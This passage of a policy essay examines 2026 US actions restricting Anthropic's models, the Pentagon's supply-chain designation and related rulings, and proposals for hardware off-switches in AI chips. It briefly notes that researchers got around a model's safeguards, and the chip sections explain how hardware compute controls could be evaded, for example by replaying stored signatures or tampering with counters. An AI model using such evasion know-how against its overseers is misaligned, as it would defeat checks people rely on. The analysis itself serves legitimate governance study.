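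Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Asking users for passports would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' sales tools, coding software and automated agents. An American firm with a foreign contractor might have broken the order without anyone there opening Claude.

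The government gave several reasons for acting. In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the action. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned "reluctantly" to export controls after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. One senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Another said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened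 its own security, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*.

The reason for a control affects when it should end. A control imposed because of a flaw should end when the company fixes the flaw, while one that protects weak government systems should last until someone repairs those systems, whatever the company does.

Anthropic replied that officials had given it no written details and that the flaw was narrow. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law. A person close to the company told Fox Business that the first call was simply a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Another told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and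 approved it.

Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had produced the same results as those in Amazon's report. If so, a consistent rule would have restricted those models too, but the government left them alone. The best counterargument is that the other models were less capable than Mythos, so flaws in their safeguards mattered less. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had reached Mythos's full abilities, and Anthropic denied that anyone had. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers produced.

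Amazon's role in the affair does not fit Olson's account of lobbying very well. Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor, so it lacked the obvious motive for going to the government that a rival with a grievance would have had.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that it said stopped the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the safeguard also refused more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about flaws, and staff and computing power for joint research. The speed of the fix supports the government's claim that its request was reasonable, but it does not show that the danger justified cutting off everyone in the meantime.

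The order's effects also bear on Justice Jackson's argument. Lutnick wrote a selective order that did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not tell its customers apart, so the burden fell on all of them. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order. An American company with staff in Canada sued. Officials relented after 18 days. Anthropic's concessions may explain that better than the protests do, but if the order had cut off only foreigners, it would surely have caused less trouble at home.

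### An old power in a new place

Lutnick relied on two existing powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert Reuters consulted said the department had never used it before. The second lets BIS send "is informed" letters to individual companies, in this case to keep goods from the military intelligence services of certain countries.

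In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thought the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do. But it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if the foreigner never receives the code or the technology. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they thought BIS had none.

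The control fits the definition of drift because it had a legitimate purpose but not legitimate targets. Such powers are meant to keep a hacking tool from Russian military intelligence, not from the Canadian staff of the company that sued. There was also no new public decision. Lutnick wrote to one company, and the public learned what the letter said because journalists saw copies. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of new models, which deliberately avoided licences.

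It is still only one use of the power, and the department withdrew it, so it does not yet amount to drift.

### From a ban to a list

Lutnick's actions before the order ended give some evidence of what might follow. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies that he named in an annex to a second letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.

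On 12 June, access depended on a person's nationality. Two weeks later, the annex exempted the foreign staff of listed organisations, which made access depend on the employer instead. A French engineer at a listed American bank could now use Mythos 5, while an engineer doing the same job at a bank in Paris could not. The change makes some sense, since an American employer can supervise its staff and officials can punish the employer. But the only criterion Lutnick published for being on the list was being a "trusted" partner with appropriate safeguards.

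In April Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, but by late June the Commerce Department did. Officials had reportedly worried that Anthropic had admitted partners too close to China, including a South Korean telecoms company. That is a fair reason for a government to check a private company's choices. But Glasswing was meant to help defenders repair widely used software, and some of those defenders work abroad. The European Union had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June, and it lost the offer within days.

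The government kept some influence after the legal restriction had ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials on which other partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5, although no licence required it to. Such informal control is harder to challenge than the June order because there is no decision for a court to overturn.

OpenAI had a similar experience without receiving any order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released its GPT-5.6 models to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step. According to Axios, OpenAI had complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable. OpenAI's treatment is some evidence that officials were worried about hacking and not only about Anthropic. They also extended a control from one company to another without publishing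 a rule for either.

### The Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic began over an exemption that had let American defence and intelligence agencies use Claude since 2024 on easier terms than other customers. Anthropic's military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military was using the model and had no technical means of stopping it.

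For a long time the limits did not trouble the Pentagon. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

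On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which would mean declaring the company essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without limits.

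Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. He made the formal designation on 3 March, and three days later his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. According to Chatham House, no American company had received this designation before.

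The dispute differs slightly from Buterin's forecast that governments would exempt their militaries from safety rules they impose on others. Here a private company set the rule and had already granted most of the exemption, and the government punished it for withholding the rest. Then, on 5 June, a national security directive extended the Pentagon's demand to all AI suppliers by requiring agencies to end contracts with any that limit how the government uses their technology.

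### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had acted under two separate laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and they came out differently.

| | Defence procurement law | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful retaliation | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
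| Position in mid-November | Struck down | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

Lin found the government's evidence thin. Its whole case was a four-page memorandum that officials had written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum assumed that Anthropic could access its models once the military was running them, a claim the government had since backed away from. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had dealt with it in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

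Judge Lin saw no sign in officials' conduct that they feared sabotage. They had threatened to declare Anthropic essential, and after designating it they kept negotiating a contract, telling the company "we are very close here". In August they were still discussing work with its Mythos model. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing, though she accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whomever it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

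The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed an active military conflict against a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested putting aside "all the crazy rhetoric" and asking whether the Pentagon still had a real concern about an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer answered that the main issue was trust, and that Anthropic might well think of new red lines.

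MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that in September the government told the court that Lin's ruling did not help Anthropic, because the two designations were distinct actions. Three weeks later Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao ruled for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they held the Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking that having Claude in its systems posed the kind of risk the act covers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

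Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even with no sign of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

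The two rulings tested a decision about one user differently. Katsas asked whether a reasonable official could have reached it on security grounds, while Lin asked whether these officials actually had. A court that asks only whether a security justification was possible will rarely catch targeting.

Whether the designation counts as drift depends on the same disagreement. If these laws exist to stop sabotage, a dispute over contract terms falls outside their purpose. Hegseth gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. If the laws also cover suppliers the military cannot rely on, he used them as Congress intended, though nobody had used them that way before. Either way, one case is too few to show a trend.

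### Punishment or caution

Those who see political targeting can point to Anthropic's record of opposing the administration. The company had fought the administration's attempt to override state AI laws and had given money to political groups that took the same side. For months, Sacks had accused it of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation. In Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem*, the researcher Valerie Wirtschafter compares Anthropic's treatment with that of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. In her 2025 tests, Anthropic's model, Claude, was among the most likely to refuse to take a political position, while Grok's answers had moved toward Musk's own views. The Pentagon was still bringing Grok into its classified systems. Wirtschafter warns that political quizzes are a poor measure of bias in a chatbot, but her comparison weakens the claim that bias was the problem.

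The case that these were ordinary security decisions starts with the "any lawful use" clause, which Hegseth ordered for all suppliers seven weeks before he acted against one. A military that plans around a supplier's product has good reason to object if the supplier can veto some of its uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses. The June order can be defended on the ground that Anthropic itself had publicly called Mythos too dangerous to release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that a company that calls its own product a weapon at every launch should expect a government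 to believe it.

Kahn also quotes Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration and later became a critic of it. Ball could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". He found it odd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models. Saunders suggests that this confusion is one harm of using such power without an open process, since even a sympathetic insider cannot tell a principled decision from a vendetta.

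The Pentagon's general clause explains why it stopped buying Claude, but not why a defence contractor should have had to stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence. A buyer who merely dislikes a seller's terms has no need to drive away the seller's other customers. That part of Hegseth's action looks like punishment, and Lin struck it down, calling it a secondary boycott. The surviving part, which excludes Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, looks much more like a buyer's choice.

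Punishment explains the June order less well. The government acted on a report from a company that had every reason to want Anthropic to prosper, lifted the order after 18 days and put similar pressure on OpenAI. Haste and alarm would explain most of this. Bad relations may still have mattered, because officials who already distrusted Anthropic were less likely to give it the benefit of the doubt. One of them told Fox Business that Anthropic had lost their trust because of its response.

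### What is different about AI

Export controls normally work through thousands of exporters, and British website blocking works through dozens of internet providers. But only a handful of companies make the strongest AI models, so one letter from Lutnick was enough to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people by the end of the evening. This concentration makes it easy to single out a supplier, but it also means that the target can afford to fight. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and its supporters in the Pentagon case included 149 former judges, retired military officers and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

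Users don't have those advantages. Anthropic went to court over its own designation, but it negotiated over the June order, and a customer sued. A supplier has to keep dealing with the government, so it may accept conditions that its customers, especially foreign ones, would have resisted.

The customers could still turn to other models, including Anthropic's older ones. Within a day of the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu had published a new model, GLM-5.2, for anyone to download. A control on a few American firms becomes less effective as such substitutes improve. The users harmed longest are then those who obey the rules and need the best model, such as the engineers who defend a foreign hospital's network.

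AI models also have more uses than most goods that governments control. A regulator can describe a dangerous chip by its speed, but people may use the same model to repair a bank's software or to rob the bank. Officials and companies therefore look at the user instead. Anthropic has proposed one alternative, which is to score each weakness in a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Such a standard could apply to every developer in the same way. Someone would still have to do the scoring, however, and Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell AI.

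Refusing to supply a general technology also does more harm to the person refused. Someone who cannot buy dynamite can still do most jobs, but a programmer who loses access to a leading model loses help with nearly everything. Because the model can do so much, its supplier must also decide which uses are acceptable, including some that are major election issues. A government can easily interpret those decisions as opposition, as the Pentagon did.

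AI companies also know a good deal about their customers, including their payment details and often their location. OpenAI verifies the identity of people who do security work, and Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect attempts to bypass the safeguards. Each practice has a sensible purpose, but would also help an official find or exclude a particular user. Saunders reports that the economist Tyler Cowen doubts a rule limiting access to US citizens could work, because a foreigner can hire an American or fake a credential. He is probably right about determined spies, but less so about ordinary customers.

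Greenberg Traurig advised companies after the June order to consider checking the nationality of everyone who uses AI in their business. If they do, the next such order will be much easier to obey. Anthropic could then cut off only foreigners, and the Americans who complained in June would hardly notice.

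## An all-or-nothing switch for AI chips

Anthropic cut off all its customers in June 2026 because it could not tell which of them were foreign. Buterin would deliberately build a similar limit into AI chips. The switch he sketches in *d/acc* would let a few international bodies stop most of the world's large AI data centres at once, but it would not let them exempt a friend's data centre or stop only an enemy's.

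### How the switch would work

Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would fit every industrial AI chip with a trusted component that lets the chip run only if it receives three digital signatures each week. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Three major international bodies, which Buterin doesn't name, would each hold a secret key, and at least one would have no military ties.

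In an ordinary week, all three bodies publish their signatures. Data centre operators download the signatures and pass them to their chips, which check them and run for another week. A chip needs all three signatures, so any one body can start a pause by not signing, but all three must sign to end it.

The signatures contain nothing about any particular chip. A signature that keeps a company's chips running in Virginia also works in Shenzhen or in an army's data centre, so the signers cannot approve one owner and refuse another.

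The signers could still cheat by signing in secret and giving the result to one favoured military. Buterin suggests an optional safeguard against this, in which chips would also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. Such a proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The signatures would then work only once they were published, and they would work for everybody.

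The switch has no partial setting, so whether it could deliver the 90 to 99 per cent cut Buterin wants depends on how much of the world's compute runs on chips that have it. If 95 per cent does, withholding the signatures would leave only the other 5 per cent, on consumer hardware and older chips. The signers could make a milder cut by signing one week in ten, which would let every data centre run for about five weeks a year. That would suit a laboratory with long calculations to finish, but not a hospital that needs its software every day.

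Buterin leaves out consumer devices because he does not want governments putting kill switches in people's laptops. He also thinks the nuisance of fetching signatures every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices. But someone has to define what counts as an industrial chip, and manufacturers would have reason to design around the definition, as Nvidia did with American export limits.

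### Licences for individual chips

Most other proposals for building controls into chips let an authority treat individual chips differently. With offline licensing, for example, the authority issues a signed licence that allows a particular chip to do a set amount of work. The chip then stops until the owner loads another licence. The owner can transfer the licence on a storage device, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

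Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a version that would be hard to remove. A manufacturer would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through each chip, and each block would control some operation that the chip cannot do without. The licensing then works in four steps:

1. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority.
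2. The authority signs that number and returns it as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner has hidden and disconnected. Attackers normally need to succeed only once, but Petrie spreads the blocks widely so that an attacker would have to disable most of them in every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100. The main aim is to stop a secret project with perhaps a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Petrie treats a government that openly attacks chips in its possession as a harder case.

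This design gives the authority far more decisions to make than Buterin's does. In Petrie's example, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and each block gets two licences a day, for a total of two billion licences a day. Computers would issue them automatically, but an official could tell the computers to skip one owner. Petrie leaves open who the authority would be, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement.

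Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server in less than about 17 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key to a device near the server.

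This kind of check only locates chips. Petrie and colleagues describe a region lock that turns it into a switch by disabling any chip that cannot confirm its location. Their operating licence is simpler, because officials can refuse an owner directly.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips could be designed to stop working unless their owners regularly install a firmware update, perhaps every three months. If every owner receives the same update, whoever issues it has something close to Buterin's switch. If the issuer can send different updates to different owners, the same feature is a selective control.

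### Old signatures and new ones

Buterin's design has a technical problem that *d/acc* does not discuss. Suppose, for example, that the signers number their weekly signatures, and each chip has a counter that records the last number it accepted. The chip accepts only the next number, and each signature lets it run for a week, which it measures by counting its own operations. After 100 weeks the signers stop signing.

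A chip that has run the whole time has reached 100 and stops without signature 101. A chip that has sat in a warehouse still has its counter at 0. Its owner can give it signatures 1 to 100 in order, all of them public and genuine, and it will run for 100 weeks. That is almost two years, the whole length of the pause Buterin has in mind. Even a chip in ordinary use, if it had run only half the time, would be at 50 and could run for another 50 weeks.

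Storing chips is expensive because newer ones soon outperform them. At $30,000 each, 100,000 idle chips would tie up $3 billion. A start-up could not afford that, but a large military could, and militaries routinely store equipment they hope not to need. The design would then unintentionally exempt the users who most worry Buterin.

Manufacturers could reduce the problem by setting each chip's counter to the latest number when they make it. A chip made in week 60 and stored until the pause would then have 40 weeks left instead of 100.

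A trusted clock inside the chip would do better, because the chip could reject any signature from an earlier week. But the clock needs power for years, and an owner might drain its battery or slow it down. A chip that has lost track of time must either stop working permanently or let somebody reset its clock, in which case it needs a way to check that the new date is right.

Petrie's random numbers solve the problem of old signatures. The chip accepts only a signature on the number it has just produced, which nobody could have signed in advance. However, the signer now has to sign for each chip separately, and can withhold a signature from any one of them.

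This trade-off seems hard to avoid. A chip with no clock receives only the information its owner passes to it, so it can verify that a message is new only if the message includes something new from the chip itself. But this also lets the signer treat that chip differently from others.

There may be a partial way round this. Owners could submit their chips' random numbers to a public file each week, and the three bodies could sign one fingerprint of the whole file. Each chip would check that its number was in the file, which for a million chips takes a chain of about 20 smaller fingerprints. The signers could not pick out a rival's chips, because random numbers do not show who owns the chips. They could still sign a file containing only one military's numbers, and publishing the file would expose this but not prevent it.

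| Design | Can old signatures keep a chip running in a pause? | Can the signers refuse one chip? | Can they exempt a few chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered signatures, counter starts at 0 | Yes, for up to as many weeks as they have signed | No | Only with a secret signature |
| Numbered signatures, counter set at the factory | Yes, for up to the weeks since manufacture | No | Only with a secret signature |
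| Weekly signatures and a trusted clock | No, if the clock is sound | No | Only with a secret signature |
| A signed random number for each chip | No | Yes | Yes |
| One signature on a public file of random numbers | No | Only if someone leaves its number out | Yes, by signing a short file |

For Buterin's purposes, a counter set at the factory looks like the best of these. It rules out favours if chips also demand proof of publication, and its main weakness is a stockpile that inspectors might find. It would also work with Petrie's security blocks, which do not have to use random numbers. In one variant Petrie describes, each block keeps a counter in antifuses, tiny components that a chip can change only once and permanently. Five years of weekly signatures would need about 260 antifuses per block. Petrie warns that writing to them takes a high voltage from outside the block. If an owner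 could cut off that supply, the counter would stop and the chip might accept the same signature for ever.

Some other security measures also make a switch more selective. To limit the damage from a stolen key, Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. The authority could then also refuse a whole batch, which might have gone to a single buyer. In case public-key cryptography fails, he suggests that some blocks rely on secrets stored in the chip. Each block needs its own secret, or an attacker who read one could unlock all the others. The authority would then have to answer each block individually.

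### Chips without the switch

A government that controls a chip factory could order chips for its armed forces and leave the switch out. This objection is especially awkward for Buterin because he fears militaries. He proposes random inspection. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes. If 1 per cent of a factory's chips lacked the switch, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

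The calculation is valid only if the sample comes from everything the factory makes. An army that wanted unmarked chips would try to keep them out of the pile inspectors sample from, so inspectors would also need to count the silicon going into the factory and compare it with what comes out. This is feasible because very few factories can make the most advanced chips, but their host governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

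Buterin can reasonably say that the switch would still make an exemption harder to get, provided the military's ordinary chips have it too. If a law orders data centres to shut down, a military can ignore it the same day and keep using the chips it already has. If those chips have the switch, the military has to plan years ahead, hide a production line for chips without it and risk discovery. A government that refused to put the switch in its military's chips would have exempted the military from the start.

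The switch handles smuggling better than export controls do. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, which would be roughly a million chips of the H200's generation. A smuggled chip still contains the switch, so it will stop when all the others do.

Older chips without the switch would remain a problem for several years. Suppose that every new industrial chip has the switch from a certain date, the world's total compute doubles each year, and nobody scraps an old chip. The old chips would still provide 10 per cent of all compute after 3.3 years and 1 per cent after 6.6 years. If compute tripled each year, they would fall to those shares after 2.1 and 4.2 years. A government that wanted a 90 per cent cut in 2030 would have to start fitting switches by late 2026 or late 2027, depending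 on the growth rate. Petrie has proposed a quicker stopgap, an off-switch in firmware that uses the security hardware already in many chips, but he thinks that skilled attackers might defeat it by physical means.

Buterin concedes that the switch could only be temporary. He expects anything that needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. A pause would give people time to improve defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation, but they would still need those defences.

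### The people with the keys

Under the unanimity rule, a person trying to keep the chips running through a dangerous period would have to corrupt all three bodies, but corrupting any one of them would be enough to stop the chips. The rule therefore reduces the harm from the first kind of corruption and increases the harm from the second.

Accidental stoppages are a similar problem. If each body fails to sign in one week out of 100, because of a cyberattack, a funding dispute or a political quarrel, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year is about 79 per cent. Requiring only two signatures would cut the chance to about 1.5 per cent, but two bodies could then keep the chips running against the third's wishes. Publishing four weeks' signatures in advance would keep the chips running through short failures, but a pause would then take four weeks to take effect.

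Buterin's claim that merely having the switch would do little harm to developers until somebody used it seems too optimistic, because the signing keys could be destroyed or stolen from the day the first chips leave the factory. Petrie points out that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently, and recommends encrypted backups in several countries. An attacker who stole the keys could keep all the chips running during a pause.

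Advances in code-breaking add another risk. To prevent tampering, Petrie would build the public key permanently into the circuit, so it could not be replaced later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that eight technology companies and the US government have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Petrie's main design uses an older kind of signature. Anyone who broke it could forge licences and keep the chips running against the authority's wishes. Petrie therefore recommends that each chip contain blocks with several different signature methods, some of them resistant to quantum computers.

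Even if a signer could not threaten a single company, it could still threaten everyone. One of the three bodies might refuse to sign until it got more money or until other countries made a concession on an unrelated matter. Justice Jackson's reasoning is some reassurance, because the body would anger every government and AI company at once. But a stoppage would not hurt every country equally. A country with hardly any industrial AI chips would lose little, so a body under its influence could make the threat more credibly than one that depended on the United States. A government with a hidden stock of unmarked chips would have even more to gain, since a stoppage would weaken its rivals while its hidden chips kept running.

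### Whether anyone would use it

A pause may be so disruptive that the signers never allow one. By the time the danger is clear, businesses and public services may rely on these chips for much of their work. A pause would disrupt that work immediately, while the disaster it was meant to prevent would still be uncertain, so all three bodies would be under pressure to sign for another week.

Requiring all three signatures helps here, because the most worried body can stop the chips by withholding its own, without persuading the others. But it also makes stoppages by accident or blackmail more likely, so a designer cannot reduce one problem without worsening the other. After one unpopular stoppage, governments might well demand that manufacturers remove the switch.

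Public opinion might support a slower pace. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But the question did not mention losing services people already use, and a 90 per cent cut would take away many of them.

Larsen and Dean's plan to move compute away from research on more capable systems would hurt users much less, so governments might adopt it more readily. But Larsen and Dean think the extra year it would gain is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

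Buterin argues that governments should build the capability early and hold it in reserve. In December 2025, he still prioritized this over slowing AI development, according to Inshorts' *Vitalik Buterin rejects Sanders' call to pause AI data centres* (2025).

### Beijing, Nvidia and Congress

The politics of chip controls have so far centered on selective controls. In July 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the chip. The agency cited calls from American lawmakers for tracking features in advanced chips. It also said that, according to American experts, the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

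Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. That August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches and should not have them, because a built-in way to disable a chip would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave officials a way to decode calls. Researchers found flaws in it, and it failed. Reber also rejected the comparison with software that lets people find or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that software.

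Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument, because Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy chips that Washington could turn off. Even so, the objection that a switch creates a new target for attackers also applies to Buterin's design. Buterin would have to reply that the danger from AI is worse, and Reber's article did not address that danger.

China's complaint applies less well to Buterin's design. Beijing feared that Americans could turn off chips in China while their own kept running. If the same signatures authorised every chip, withholding them would stop American data centres too, and China could insist on a signing body that it trusted. It would be harder to convince Chinese engineers that the chip contained no hidden second switch. Petrie and colleagues propose making their security processor's design entirely open source so that any government can examine it. That would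 help, but governments could not examine the rest of the chip's design unless Nvidia published it too.

In the United States, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In mid-November negotiators were still discussing it as part of the annual defence bill, with the final text due in December. The Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a way to check for illegal diversion. Timed location checks and periodic inspections at the buyer's site would both qualify.

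Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so owners who expect a visit could move chips beforehand. Inspections under Buterin's scheme would have the same weakness if governments gave each other notice. Rehman also criticises the length of the deadlines, which grew after the first version of May 2025, and suspects that the chip industry lobbied for the extension.

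The bill covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would not apply to chips that stay in a Texas data centre. It would require proof of where chips are, but no way to turn them off. However, a chip that can prove its identity and location to a server already has much of what an operating licence needs. If Congress passes the bill, the easiest next step will probably be to refuse licences to particular chips. Buterin's switch would also need an international agreement and three new signing bodies.

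### Buterin against racing

In late November 2026, Buterin returned to the question of who should control dangerous AI in *Contra Scott on SURA*, which criticises what Scott Alexander calls "Plan C". AI companies that take safety seriously would race ahead of the others and pause together when AI was about to become dangerously powerful. They would use their lead to make one system safe, and release it just before their rivals caught up. Alexander prefers this to SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which asks worried employees to resign and speak out.

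Buterin thinks the plan, despite its gentler tone, is much the same as openly seeking American dominance. In both, people who believe they are the good side accelerate to act before the bad side can. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he warned that if several groups followed the plan, each might see the others' faster work as a threat. He suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would split a model's weights among several jurisdictions so that no single organisation held them all. Like the chip switch, this would require several parties to act together, but it would protect one model instead of stopping every data centre.

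EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds that Buterin wants to combine public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Publishing weights partly conflicts with a compute pause, because people could keep running a published model on whatever hardware remained. Training a much stronger model would still be difficult with a tenth of the world's compute or less.

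Alexander replied that he and Buterin are closer than the essay suggests. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as writing that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The two men disagree mainly about what to do if those attempts fail. Buterin's switch would make Alexander's first choice easier to enforce, but governments would have to agree on it several years before they needed it, so that enough of the world's chips would have it in time.

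## Rules and institutions that limit selective controls

Buterin's switch would take years to prepare. In the meantime, governments will keep choosing among users, so much depends on the safeguards around ordinary licences and lists. Judges can make officials prove their reasons. An outside reviewer or a deadline can reverse measures that officials would rather keep, and a standing exemption spares banks and suppliers some guesswork. If several governments have to agree, no single one can easily target an opponent. However, these safeguards do little about lobbying, and some of them give lobbyists new opportunities.

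### Making officials show their evidence

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The European Union froze his assets two days later. Nobody showed him any evidence. He sued, and in 2005 the EU's lower court ruled that it had almost no power to review a measure that came from the Security Council.

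The EU's highest court disagreed in September 2008 and annulled the freeze, because the EU had not told Kadi why it had listed him or given him a way to respond. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could fix the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the list.

Kadi sued again, and in July 2013 the court's final ruling held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons for a listing rests on solid facts. If the listed person disputes those reasons, officials have to supply the evidence, and in Kadi's case they had supplied none. The ruling challenges the premise that outsiders cannot check security decisions. Officials may keep secrets from the target, but if they also keep them from the judge, the judge decides without that evidence.

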